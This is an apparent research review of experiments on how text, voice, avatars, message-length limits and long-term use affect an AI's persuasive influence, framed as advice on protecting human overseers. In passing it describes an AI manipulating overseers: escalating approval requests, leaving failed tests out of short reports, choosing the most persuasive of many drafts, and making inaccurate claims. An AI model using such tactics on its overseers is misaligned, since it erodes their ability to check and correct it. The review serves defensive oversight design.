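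Speaking to an AI also gives it more information than typing does. Valli (2026), in *Vocal vs. typed responses in AI-Moderated Interviews*, analysed 252 interviews conducted by an AI and found that people who spoke used 236% more words than those who typed. Their answers covered only 28% more themes, so much of the extra speech was elaboration. People felt about equally willing to open up in both channels, which suggests that those who spoke didn't notice how much more they were revealing. The interviewer wasn't trying to persuade anyone, but an AI that was could use the extra detail to find out which arguments would work. An overseer who types gives the AI fewer words and no voice sample, even if the AI speaks its replies.

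## Experiments with talking AI avatars

Few experiments have randomly assigned people to type to an AI or talk to an avatar and then measured what they thought or did. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab led the two experiments closest to this design. In one, talking avatars changed people's choices and a text chatbot did not. The other found no significant difference between text, voice and avatar.

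### A whale, two celebrities and a text chatbot

In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) had 576 people in the United States choose between everyday products before and after a conversation about sustainable shopping. Participants saw four pairs of products at matching prices, such as two shampoos, and picked one from each pair without buying it. Their score, from 0 to 4, was the number of times they picked the product with less packaging.

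Four groups each spoke for at least five minutes with a different avatar: a beluga whale, a likeness of the climate activist Greta Thunberg, a likeness of the actor Emma Watson, and an unnamed "generic" woman. A fifth group typed to a chatbot with no picture, and a sixth had no conversation. Each group had about 95 people. The last two columns show results adjusted for people's starting scores and personal characteristics.

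| Group | Rise in score | Compared with no conversation | Compared with text chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beluga | 1.00 | +0.49 | +0.51 |
| Greta Thunberg | 1.07 | +0.61 | +0.60 |
| Emma Watson | 0.89 | +0.48 | +0.50 |
| Generic avatar | 0.94 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Text chatbot | 0.62 | 0.00 | – |
| No conversation | 0.57 | – | – |

All four avatars did significantly better than both the chatbot and no conversation, and they did not differ significantly from one another. The generic avatar is the fairest comparison with text because it and the chatbot had parallel instructions, the same facts about packaging and no famous identity. Its advantage over the chatbot was 0.398 low-packaging products per person, or about 40 more among the 400 choices that 100 people would make.

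The 95% confidence interval for that advantage runs from 0.103 to 0.674, which implies an adjusted standard deviation of about one product and an effect size of roughly *d* = 0.4. That is about five times the advantage of video over text that Wittenberg and colleagues found for political advertisements. It is also about the smallest effect that groups of 95 can reliably detect, so it may well be an overestimate.

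The text chatbot had no effect, which is odd given that the AI systems studied by Hackenburg and colleagues shifted opinions by about 13 points through text alone. The likely reason is that this chatbot wasn't arguing hard. Its instructions called for a neutral, everyday conversation in short turns. It could bring up refill packs once and otherwise gave figures only when asked. The experiment shows that speech and a picture can strengthen a mild message, but the avatars might have had a much smaller advantage over a text AI that was trying to persuade.

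The effect was also narrow. No avatar significantly changed people's support for climate policies, their willingness to share climate information or how much of a study bonus they would donate. On a 1-to-7 scale of environmental attitudes, the three avatars with a distinctive identity beat text by 0.20 to 0.41 points, but the generic avatar's lead of 0.11 was not significant. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn acknowledge that a spoken conversation about packaging may have made packaging more prominent in people's minds, or given them a stronger hint about which answer the researchers wanted.

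Choosing a shampoo on a screen costs nothing, whereas donating costs money. Routine approvals are more like the shampoo choice because the overseer has little at stake, so an avatar might influence them more than decisions the overseer expects to answer for.

People rated the generic avatar and the text chatbot almost identically. Both averaged 4.69 out of 7 for credibility, and for trustworthiness alone the avatar scored 4.62 and the chatbot 4.57. As in the spoken conversations about feminism, people's impressions of the AI poorly predicted its effect on them.

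The beluga relied on a made-up life story about witnessing the Arctic warm, saying the water was "warmer than when I was a young whale". An automatic classifier, whose results no human checked, found first-person testimony in 55% of the passages from the beluga's conversations and 2% of those from the chatbot's. In their feedback, 22 of the 97 participants mentioned the animals or their habitat, even though they presumably knew they weren't talking to a whale. The experiment had no typed version of the beluga, so we can't tell whether its story would have worked as well in writing.

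### Two months later

About two months after the first session, 287 of the 576 participants returned, between 45 and 52 from each group. Before they had another conversation, the beluga group scored 0.657 products higher than the group that had no conversations (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 1.098). No other group differed significantly from the no-conversation group. The estimated difference for the generic avatar group was 0.257 products, with an interval from −0.244 to 0.757, so the avatar's original effect could have lasted in full or disappeared.

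The beluga's result doesn't show that the effect of one conversation lasts two months, because participants could talk to the same avatar again between the two measurements. A technical fault left usable records of that extra session for only 142 people. Among the beluga participants who returned for the follow-up, the average score rose from 2.86 just after the first conversation to 3.24, which suggests that something besides their memory of that conversation contributed.

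Similar proportions of each group dropped out, so attrition probably didn't create the beluga's advantage. But the people who returned were older, more agreeable and more conscientious than those who dropped out, and may have taken the task more seriously. The beluga did not do significantly better than the average of the other avatars. With about 48 people per group, the follow-up could reliably detect only differences of about *d* = 0.58 or more.

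### Conversations with an older self

In *Future You*, 92 people first described their lives and hopes. For three of the four groups, a language model used each person's answers to create memories for a version of them 30 years older, and they then talked to this older self for about seven minutes. The fourth group talked to a generic assistant with a neutral voice. The main outcome was future self-continuity, or how connected people feel to their future selves.

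Compared with the generic assistant, the older self raised this sense of connection by 0.60 points in text, 0.76 by voice and 0.74 as an avatar. The avatar made the future self seem most vivid, with a gain of 1.08 points against 0.88 for voice and 0.86 for text. None of the differences between the channels was significant, and people found the AI about equally persuasive in each.

The paper concludes that the channel matters less than the quality of the conversation, and that designers don't need expensive avatars. Its sample is too small to support much confidence in these conclusions. The smallest difference it could reliably detect was *d* = 0.83, or about 0.6 points of future self-continuity. The text version's whole effect was that large, so an avatar would have had to be about twice as effective as text for the experiment to reliably detect the difference. Confirming the observed gap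 of 0.16 points between voice and text would take about 350 people in each group.

The channel seemed to affect what people talked about. Careers and business took up 53% of messages in the typed conversations. Reflections on life and the future made up 31% of messages with the avatar, 26% by voice and 19% in text. This is consistent with the idea that people reveal more about themselves through richer channels.

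### Why the two results may differ

The experiments' results may not conflict. *Future You* estimated the difference between voice and text so imprecisely that the true value could be anywhere from about 0.4 standard deviations in favour of text to 0.8 in favour of voice. The generic avatar's advantage of *d* = 0.4 in the shopping experiment is well within that range.

The two studies also measured different outcomes. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn counted choices on a task closely tied to the conversation, while *Future You* asked people how they felt about themselves. A voice might speed up a quick choice without changing how someone imagines life in 30 years.

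The word "avatar" also covered different things. In the shopping experiment, the avatars were still, stylised pictures accompanied by a synthetic voice.

| Experiment | Version | Conversation | What people saw of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Text chatbot | Typed | No character |
| Shopping | Avatars | Spoken | Still picture |
| *Future You* | Text | Typed | Still portrait of the person, aged 30 years |
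| *Future You* | Voice | Spoken, in a copy of the person's own voice | The same kind of still portrait |
| *Future You* | Avatar | Spoken, in a copy of the person's own voice | The aged portrait with a moving face |

In the shopping experiment, switching from text to an avatar added a picture and a voice and let people speak instead of type, so the experiment can't show which of these changes mattered. The wording of the AI's replies may also have differed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the chatbot's replies, but the paper doesn't name the model that wrote the spoken ones. The classifier found questions that prompt reflection in 84% of the chatbot's passages and 72% of the generic avatar's.

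In *Future You*, by contrast, even the text version came with a portrait and a personal life story, which left less for a voice to add. Of the two experiments, only this one isolates the effect of a moving face, by comparing its voice and avatar versions. Vividness was 0.20 points higher with the avatar and future self-continuity was 0.02 points lower, but both differences could easily be due to chance. Participants reported lag and poorly synchronised lips, so a better avatar might have had a larger effect.

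The shopping experiment suggests that an organisation could reduce an AI's influence on its overseers' simple choices by having them use text instead of talking to an avatar. Neither experiment shows that removing the face while keeping the voice would help.

### A text chatbot against a person on video

A text AI can be as persuasive as a video of a human speaker. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that recruited 5,198 people and tested arguments about whether undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Some chatted by text with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued in favour. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why he supported the policy. The researchers chose this video because it had been especially persuasive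 in earlier work.

Compared with an unrelated video, the chatbot raised support for immigrants' access to benefits by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, and the teacher raised it by 0.349. Five weeks later, among the 3,412 people who answered again, the effects were 0.206 and 0.196. The published *p*-value for the immediate comparison implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.07 points for the chatbot's advantage over the teacher, so neither was probably more than about 20% more effective than the other.

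Chen and colleagues then tested a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, against real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. The experiment had 5,267 participants and covered immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The advertisements did slightly better, by 0.059 points on the five-point scale, but almost the same proportion of people in both groups ended up supporting the advocated position.

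The speaker, the content and the chance to reply all changed along with the channel, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of a face. The chatbot's ability to answer objections may have compensated for its lack of a face, and an avatar could have both advantages. The chatbot also wrote only 258 words in a typical conversation about tuition fees, while the AI systems studied by Hackenburg and colleagues averaged 294 words in a single reply. A text AI that wrote more might have beaten the teacher.

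In the tuition experiment, chatbots that claimed to be human were as persuasive as those that said they were an AI (a difference of 0.00 points, with a standard error of 0.033). If the same holds on video, an avatar with a lifelike face wouldn't be much more persuasive simply because people believed it was human.

### Photorealistic faces

Commercial services can now animate a realistic face during a live conversation. *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (Barrington, Bohacek and Farid, 2026) describes 200 recorded video calls between people and such avatars. The avatars had instructions to present themselves as human, and nobody warned the participants that they would be talking to an AI. Afterwards, 80.5% said they had realised within ten seconds, and only 1% said they never had. The question itself revealed that the avatar was an AI, so some people may have exaggerated how quickly they noticed.

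People most often cited unnatural movement, followed by the tone and pattern of the voice. The avatars took an average of 3.8 seconds to reply, compared with about a quarter of a second in conversation between English speakers. Calls differ from typed chat because they put pressure on people to respond, and the delay reduces that pressure. Faster systems will presumably remove the delay.

The avatars spoke at about 153 words a minute and the people at 104, so the avatars said 46% more in almost the same speaking time. Even the avatars' speech was far slower than average reading speed, which is 238 words a minute. Barrington and colleagues didn't measure persuasion, and no published experiment appears to have compared how text and live photorealistic video affect what people believe or approve.

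Research on recorded avatars provides some indirect evidence about the effect of realism. Benadof, Cabezas and Schwartz (2026), in *Effectiveness of Humanized AI Avatars and Messenger Gender for Dental Postprocedure Instructions*, asked 650 people to imagine that they had just had dental surgery and showed them a video of aftercare instructions. On a scale from 1 to 7, their intention to follow the instructions averaged 6.52 with a real person, 6.53 with a nearly photorealistic avatar and 6.27 with a cartoon-like one. The cartoon's disadvantage was *d* = 0.28, and it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers told viewers that AI had generated the video.

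This suggests that a realistic avatar can give instructions as effectively as a person. But almost everyone intended to follow the dentist's advice, so a better messenger could have made little difference, and the experiment had no written version. The avatars also date from 2023. *Let's Get Reel* (2026), a preregistered experiment on international relations, compared AI-generated video with written formats and found that the video did not produce stronger emotional responses.

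People may prefer an avatar without being more influenced by it. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Training Tool in Clinical Psychology*, El Sawah, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) had 24 trainees practise therapy with two simulated patients that used the same language model, one that typed and one that appeared as a realistic avatar. The trainees found the avatar more useful (0.96 against 0.62 on a scale from −2 to 2), but did not rate the quality of its responses significantly higher. One trainee liked that writing gave them time to think, and said video might have added pressure to have the next question ready.

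### Reviews of avatars and other embodied agents

*A meta-analysis of the impact of the inclusion and realism* pooled 25 studies that compared computer interfaces with and without embodied agents (AIs with a visible face or body), and found larger effects on questionnaire ratings than on behaviour. The trainees' preference for the avatar fits that pattern, but in the shopping experiment the generic avatar changed choices without improving its ratings. That result needs repeating before an organisation relies on it.

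Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite several wider reviews that also don't support a consistent advantage for embodiment across tasks, including *Psychological insights into the research and practice of embodied conversational agents* (2023), which drew on 315 articles about chatbots, embodied agents and social robots. They also cite a virtual-reality study in which an embodied agent increased people's sense of presence but did not reliably lead them to choose healthier snacks.

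A face could even make an AI less able to manipulate people if it looks almost human but slightly wrong, because such faces can unsettle viewers (the "uncanny valley" effect). However, *The uncanny valley effect in embodied conversational agents* (2025), a systematic review, found contradictory results and many studies that fail to control for other differences between the agents. This evidence is too weak for an organisation to rely on an eerie face to keep its overseers alert.

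*An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) describes software that adds an avatar to a commercial voice AI without changing its speech or its replies, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of the face. If the face adds only *d* = 0.1, a comparison of the avatar with the voice alone would need about 3,200 people to detect it. To make the result relevant to oversight, researchers could ask participants to approve or reject an AI's requests, and count how many requests each group approves that it should have rejected.

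## Experiments that limit how fast and how much an AI writes

Giving an AI a voice or a face changes the social cues that accompany its words. Without changing these cues, an organisation can also limit what the AI says by making it write less or reply more slowly. The one large experiment that has tried this with a persuasive AI used only text. The restriction reduced the AI's influence by about 30%, enough for expert human persuaders to match it, but the AI still changed people's opinions considerably.

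### How far the AI led human experts

Limiting how fast and how much an AI could write was one condition in four experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, who collected 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three experiments, people discussed one of ten UK policies with a human or an AI. The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were instructed to persuade by supplying information.

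The human persuaders included randomly chosen members of the public, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, 56 world championship debaters and 19 canvassers from a UK fundraising firm. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The experts could prepare in advance and competed for cash bonuses of £1,000.

In the first two experiments, the AI moved opinions by an average of 13.9 points on a 0-to-100 scale compared with the control conversation, 6.0 points more than the debaters did. In the third experiment, the canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 8.5), and the AI moved them by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did (4.3 to 7.5).

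Poor tactics by the human persuaders don't seem to explain the gap. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were about as persuasive as the fact-based ones, and the AI's lead over them was also 6.0 points (4.4 to 7.6).

### Holding the AI to a human pace

In the second experiment, 43 debaters had a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review their own results and see what the AI would have said at key moments. The experiment also included an AI limited to roughly the debaters' speed and message length.

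| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before each message | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Debaters with coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | – |

The restricted AI and the coached debaters performed almost equally well. The AI's lead over the canvassers has a margin of error of 1.6 points, and if the margin is similar here, the AI and the debaters could still differ by a point or two.

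The restricted AI still seems to have moved opinions by about 9.7 points compared with no persuasion (13.9 minus 4.2). That is about 70% of its usual effect, with less than a fifth of its usual words per message. The 9.7 figure is approximate because 13.9 is an average over two experiments, but chance can't plausibly explain an effect that large across the restricted AI's 1,396 conversations.

Asking the models to be brief didn't work reliably, because some kept writing more than the target and others less. The researchers therefore changed the instruction every day so that the overall average would come out at 51 words. If *p* is the share of the conversations already collected and *M* is the average message length so far, the new target was

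(51 − *pM*) / (1 − *p*)

words. For example, if messages had averaged 60 words over the first 40% of conversations, the models would next have to aim for 45. This is good enough for an experiment, where only the average matters, but an overseer could still receive some very long messages. An organisation would need software that rejects anything over the limit.

Hackenburg and colleagues never tested the delay and the length limit separately. The length limit probably accounts for most of their combined effect, since a delay doesn't change what each message contains. A delay might still help by giving people time to think of objections. However, opinions formed with little thought tend to fade quickly, so if the unrestricted AI had succeeded by rushing people, its effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders' effect. When the researchers contacted people again months later, the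 AI had kept 14% of its effect and the human persuaders had kept 5%. The human figure is imprecise, so this is only weak evidence against the value of a delay.

Separating the effects of the two limits wouldn't take a very large study. The AI's lead over the canvassers had a standard error of about 0.8 points, and the researchers aimed for about 1,000 conversations with each group of human persuaders. With similar precision, an experiment that added only a delay or only a length limit could reliably detect a loss of about 2.3 points, a little over half the loss from both limits together.

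### Why writing less made the AI less persuasive

The restriction cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, human persuaders were only 0.9 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 3.0 points less to 1.1 points more).

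People's ratings of their partner fit this explanation. The restriction lowered ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much people felt they had learned by about 11.8 points out of 100. Ratings of how well the AI understood them fell by 6.8 points, and ratings of how enjoyable it was fell by 6.4. People also rated the restricted AI as 7.5 points more human-like, but this probably matters little for persuasion, since chatbots that claimed to be human were no more persuasive in the tuition experiment by Chen and colleagues.

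The models partly made up for the restriction by making more claims per word. Words per message fell by 81%, but claims per conversation fell by only 68%. If the number of messages stayed about the same, each hundred words contained about 70% more claims.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had already identified claims as important. In the study, 76,977 UK adults each talked to one of 19 models, in conversations covering 707 political issues. The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight instructions for how to persuade. Telling it to supply facts and evidence worked best and moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Two methods from research on human persuaders did worse than that basic instruction: appealing to the listener's moral values, and "deep canvassing",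 which begins by drawing out the listener's views.

Instructions that produced more claims also tended to produce more persuasion, at a rate of about 0.30 points per claim (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.38). At that rate, losing 25 claims would have cost the restricted AI 7.5 points, but it lost only 4.2. Extra claims may add less when there are already many of them. One simple way to express this is to assume that the effect falls by a fixed amount every time the number of claims halves. The AI's results with 37 and 12 claims would then give

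effect ≈ 13.9 − 2.6 × log₂(37 / number of claims).

By this formula, an AI limited to six claims would move opinions by about 7 points, and one limited to three claims by 4.5. These figures extrapolate well beyond the data and may be too low. In the *Levers* study, the average condition moved people by 9.4 points with only 5.6 claims, although the two studies may have counted claims somewhat differently.

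An AI's persuasiveness also depends on more than how many claims it makes. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a separate model to predict which reply would persuade someone most, then used it to choose among at least 12 drafts of each message. This made two open models 2.32 points more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At the usual rate, those claims would explain about 0.35 points, so the rest must come from something else about the chosen replies. A length limit wouldn't prevent an AI from writing many short drafts and sending the most effective one.

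The coached debaters' results show that skill still matters when length is limited. Their messages were only slightly longer than those of the uncoached debaters, but they scored about two points closer to the AI. The comparison is rough because the two groups were in different experiments. Still, an AI that practised writing persuasive 55-word messages might regain some of the persuasiveness it lost under the limit.

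Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell from their data why more claims persuade more. Each claim may add a little, or the number of claims may make a case look strong. Either way, limiting the number of claims should make an AI less persuasive to any reader. But a long list may also work because it is more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular reader. An AI that has worked with the same overseer for months might already know that argument and need only one sentence to make it.

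There is little sign so far that models can reliably find such an argument. In the *Levers* study, giving a model information about the person, such as their initial opinion and reasons or their political background, made it only 0.43 points more persuasive. A model would have much more information than that after a long working relationship.

### More claims, and more false ones

Much of the AI's influence came from its factual claims, but these were less accurate when it made more of them. Overall, 81% of the claims in the *Levers* study were accurate. When instructed to supply information, GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, and its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

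The inaccuracy doesn't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Telling one model to use fabricated information increased its share of false claims by 2.5 percentage points but didn't make it more persuasive (a change of −0.73 points, which was not significant). *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, which helped run the study, suggests that models may run out of reliable facts as they add more claims.

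In the most persuasive conditions of the *Levers* study, the AI moved opinions by 15.9 points and made 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. In the average condition, it made 5.6 claims per conversation, 16% of them inaccurate. An overseer would therefore have to find six or seven false claims in a typical conversation under the most persuasive conditions, compared with about one in the average condition.

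Limiting the number of claims also makes checking them more practical. If each takes five minutes to verify, 37 claims take about three hours and 12 take one hour. This benefit doesn't depend on whether the overseer can resist persuasion, and it may be at least as useful as the 4.2-point drop in influence. The people in these experiments weren't asked to check claims, and they were poor at noticing false ones.

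### A conversation against a single message

An organisation could go further and replace the conversation with one written report. In the *Levers* study, some people read a single 200-word persuasive message instead of talking to the AI. Conversations with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points more than its single message did, and conversations with GPT-4.5 moved them 3.60 points more.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues give these advantages as 41% and 52%, and report effects of 6.1 and 6.9 points for static messages. But their baseline for GPT-4o would make its advantage 48%. By either figure, the single message had roughly two-thirds of the conversation's influence, close to what the restricted AI kept.

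This comparison also changed two things at once. The conversations averaged seven turns, so people usually read much more than 200 words, and the AI could answer their objections. The study can't show how much of the advantage came from each. If length was the main reason, an organisation could allow short questions and answers without giving the AI much more influence, but if answering objections was the reason, even short exchanges would be risky.

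*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments from May 2024 in which neither tailoring a message nor holding a conversation was clearly more persuasive than one general message. GPT-4 argued against people's views on immigration (1,862 participants) and school education (1,819). Some participants read a general message or one tailored to them. Others had a six-turn conversation in which the AI either argued with them directly or encouraged them to find their own reasons for changing their minds. All four approaches moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 points.

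These results conflict less with the *Levers* study than they seem to. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect differences of two points or more. But an advantage of 41 to 52% over a message that moves people by 2.5 to 4 points is about one to two points, which the experiments could easily have missed.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) also found no significant difference between single messages and conversations, but it measured the AI's lead over human persuaders rather than the AI's persuasiveness alone. It combined 12 comparisons between AI and humans from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The AI's lead was 0.05 standard deviations smaller with single messages than with conversations, and the uncertainty ran from 0.20 smaller to 0.10 larger. The result can't show whether removing the conversation weakens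 an AI, because the lead stays the same if conversation makes humans and AI more persuasive by the same amount.

When Hölbling and colleagues adjusted for both the model and the subject, single messages did significantly worse than conversations, by 0.49 standard deviations. That analysis estimated six quantities from only 12 results, and they warn that it may fit chance patterns. The effects of format and model were also hard to separate, because all the conversations used GPT-4 or Claude models, while most of the single messages came from versions of GPT-3. Their search for studies ended in May 2025, before the *Levers* study or the experiments with the debaters appeared.

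The *Levers* study is the best available guide because it compared the two formats directly, using the same models and far more people. It suggests that a written report would reduce an AI's influence by about a third compared with an open chat. A report is also better suited to checking, since the overseer can read it without replying. But when a claim is unclear, the overseer needs another way to find out what it means, preferably from someone other than the AI.

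### What a voice would take away

None of these experiments used speech, but they suggest how switching from text to voice could reduce persuasion. At ordinary speeds, people hear 37% fewer words than they could read in the same time. If the number of claims fell by the same share, an AI that makes 37 claims in text would make about 23 by voice. Persuasion would then fall by about 1.7 points, according to the halving formula.

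That is close to what richer cues might add. In experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, political video had an advantage of roughly two points out of 100 over a transcript. A study that compared text with voice over the same number of minutes might therefore find no difference, because losing claims to slower delivery could roughly cancel out the influence that voice adds.

The loss would be larger if people expect an AI to take short turns when it speaks. A 294-word reply takes almost two minutes to say aloud, and few people would listen to several without interrupting. But people speak much faster than they type, so a spoken conversation leaves time for more turns, which give the AI more chances to answer objections.

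Hearing a claim may also have less effect than reading it. In Chaiken's experiment, listeners remembered fewer of the law student's arguments than readers did. If many claims persuade by making the case look strong, speech may weaken that impression too, because a listener can't see a long list. Nobody has measured how the number of claims affects persuasion in spoken conversations with an AI.

An organisation shouldn't rely on voice to limit how much information an AI conveys, though, because a developer can speed the voice up and many systems show text while they speak. An AI that talks an overseer through a full written report still conveys every claim in it, and adds the social cues of a voice.

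### From opinions to approvals

The restricted AI changed opinions less, but it might still collect as many approvals. Hackenburg and colleagues measured an action in their fourth experiment, in which 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023.

Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 11.6) and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence (16.6 to 26.0), a difference of 14.7 pence (11.3 to 18.1). The AI persuaded more people to donate, and those who donated also gave more. When the researchers offered people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI's nor the canvassers' earlier conversations had a detectable effect on donations.

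The AI in this experiment had no limit on speed or length, so the size of its lead doesn't show what a limit would do. It may also have succeeded for a different reason. It was instructed to explain concretely what a donation would achieve, but people rated it further ahead of the canvassers on helping them plan how to act (15.0 points) and on building their commitment (12.6 points) than on explaining the impact (10.3 points). These ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced.

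Asking for a small commitment and then a larger one takes few words. "Can you approve the test run first?" would fit easily into a 55-word message, and so would a request for full release an hour later. In the petition experiments, giving people information was the least effective of eight strategies for collecting signatures. If approvals work like signatures, a length limit that mainly removes facts would leave the more effective tactics in place.

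Hackenburg and colleagues chose 51 words to match human debaters, not to make the AI safer. No published experiment has measured how persuasive an AI is when it can write only one sentence or only choose from a fixed list of answers. An AI restricted to a fixed list could not make arguments, so this should reduce persuasion much more than a 55-word limit. However, an overseer who trusts the AI may still follow its answer.

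The restricted AI also wasn't trying to get something harmful past a person whose job was to stop it. Participants could leave after two turns, and AISI doubts that people would choose to have such long, dense political conversations outside a paid survey. An overseer has less choice, because reading what the AI writes is part of the job.

A short word limit could make it easier for an AI to manipulate people by omission, because an AI with only 55 words has a good excuse for leaving failed tests out of its report. An organisation could address this by using separate software to show the overseer the complete test results and limiting only the length of the AI's explanation.

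## Studies of attachment over weeks of text and voice use

Most of the experiments so far lasted minutes, but an overseer may work with the same AI every day for months and could come to like it or feel that they need it. Researchers measure this mainly as emotional dependence, which means distress at losing access to an AI or needing it for comfort. A four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI compared text with voice and found no reliable difference in dependence. A larger British trial found that an AI can increase people's attachment through the way it writes.

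### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, gave each participant a ChatGPT account and asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to text, a voice with a neutral, professional personality, or a voice with an engaging one. They also assigned some people a personal prompt each day, such as reflecting on a treasured memory, and others a practical one, such as learning to save money. The rest could talk about anything. Combining the three channel conditions with the three kinds of conversation produced nine groups, averaging 109 people each.

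Questionnaires covered four outcomes:

| Outcome | Scale | First measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | Start of the trial |
| Socialising with real people | 0 to 5 | Start of the trial |
| Emotional dependence on the AI | 1 to 5 | End of the first week |
| Problematic (compulsive or unhealthy) use | 1 to 5 | End of the first week |

On average, participants were less lonely and socialised less at the end of the trial than at the start. All of them used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether using it caused either change.

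The first version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, from March 2025, reported less loneliness, dependence and problematic use with both the engaging and the neutral voice than with text, after adjusting for time spent. People who began with high dependence also improved more with the engaging voice than with text. But people who used the neutral voice for longer socialised less and had more problematic use than people who used text. The revised version reported no significant effect of either the channel or the kind of conversation on any of the four outcomes.

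In both versions, people who used ChatGPT more did worse, whichever group they were in. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) divided participants into tenths by time spent. The heaviest users socialised significantly less by the end and became more dependent. Across all participants, time spent had a correlation of −0.217 with the change in socialising, so it accounted for about 5% of the variation.

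Time spent may not have caused these changes, because participants chose how long to talk. Those who socialised less at the start used ChatGPT slightly more. Researchers can adjust for differences between participants at the start, but less easily for events during the month. For example, someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more.

By Lehr's rule, the trial, with about 327 people in each channel, could reliably detect a difference of about *d* = 0.22, or a slightly smaller one after adjusting for starting scores. A large effect of voice on dependence is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. The trial could also have missed any attachment that formed quickly, because it first measured dependence after a week of use.

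Other features of the trial could also have hidden a difference. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, only 981 finished, and those who disliked their assigned channel may have been more likely to leave. People in the voice groups could type as well as speak. Participants averaged only 5.32 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the month. An overseer who spoke to an AI for two hours a day would exceed that total on the second day.

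### Why voice looked better in one analysis

In the March 2025 paper, the analysis of final scores favoured voice, but the week-by-week analysis found no significant effect of the channel. In both analyses, Fang and colleagues adjusted for time spent, so that adjustment can't by itself explain the difference.

The more likely reason is that the analysis of final scores counted each participant five times. It has 4,896 degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of independent observations minus the number of quantities estimated. With 981 participants, it should have fewer than 981, but the reported figure fits the 4,905 weekly records, five per participant. If each final score was counted five times, the standard errors are too small by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. An effect that appeared to be three standard errors from zero would then be only 1.3 away, well short of the 1.96 needed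 for significance. This is an inference from the published figures, but it fits the revised paper's finding of no significant effect.

Even with correct standard errors, adjusting for time spent can mislead, because the channel may itself change how long people talk. In the trial, the heaviest tenth of users most often came from the group that had the engaging voice and a free choice of topic. If a voice makes people more dependent by keeping them talking, an analysis that holds time constant leaves out that harm.

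The adjustment also compares different kinds of people. Suppose that people type for an average of 5 minutes a day or speak for 7, and that those who need company more talk for longer in either channel. Let *v* be 1 for voice and 0 for text, and let *n* be a person's need for company, which averages zero in both groups:

minutes = 5 + 2*v* + *n*

dependence = 2 + 0.1*n* + 0.05 × minutes

In this invented example, voice increases dependence only by making people talk for longer.

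| Comparison | Text | Voice | Voice minus text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole group, on average | 2.25 | 2.35 | +0.10 |
| People who talk for 9 minutes a day | 2.85 | 2.65 | −0.20 |

Someone who types for 9 minutes has a need of 4, while someone who speaks for 9 minutes has a need of only 2, because voice kept them talking longer than text would have. Among people who spend equal time, voice therefore appears to reduce dependence by 0.20, although it increases it by 0.10.

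It is unclear how much this distorted the actual trial. An organisation choosing between text and voice should rely on the unadjusted comparison, because the channel will also affect how long its overseers talk. If it plans to fix session length, it needs evidence from a trial that also fixed it.

### Heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode

Phang and colleagues also studied how people use ChatGPT outside the trial. They ran automatic classifiers on 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024 to find emotional cues, such as users seeking support or ChatGPT calling them by pet names. Most kinds of cue appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text.

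These users had chosen their channel, so the difference isn't strong evidence that voice makes conversations more emotional. When the trial assigned people at random, voice users didn't clearly express more emotion than text users, and ChatGPT's messages contained emotional cues more often in text than in either voice. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want emotional engagement tend to choose voice, which would explain the large difference in ordinary use.

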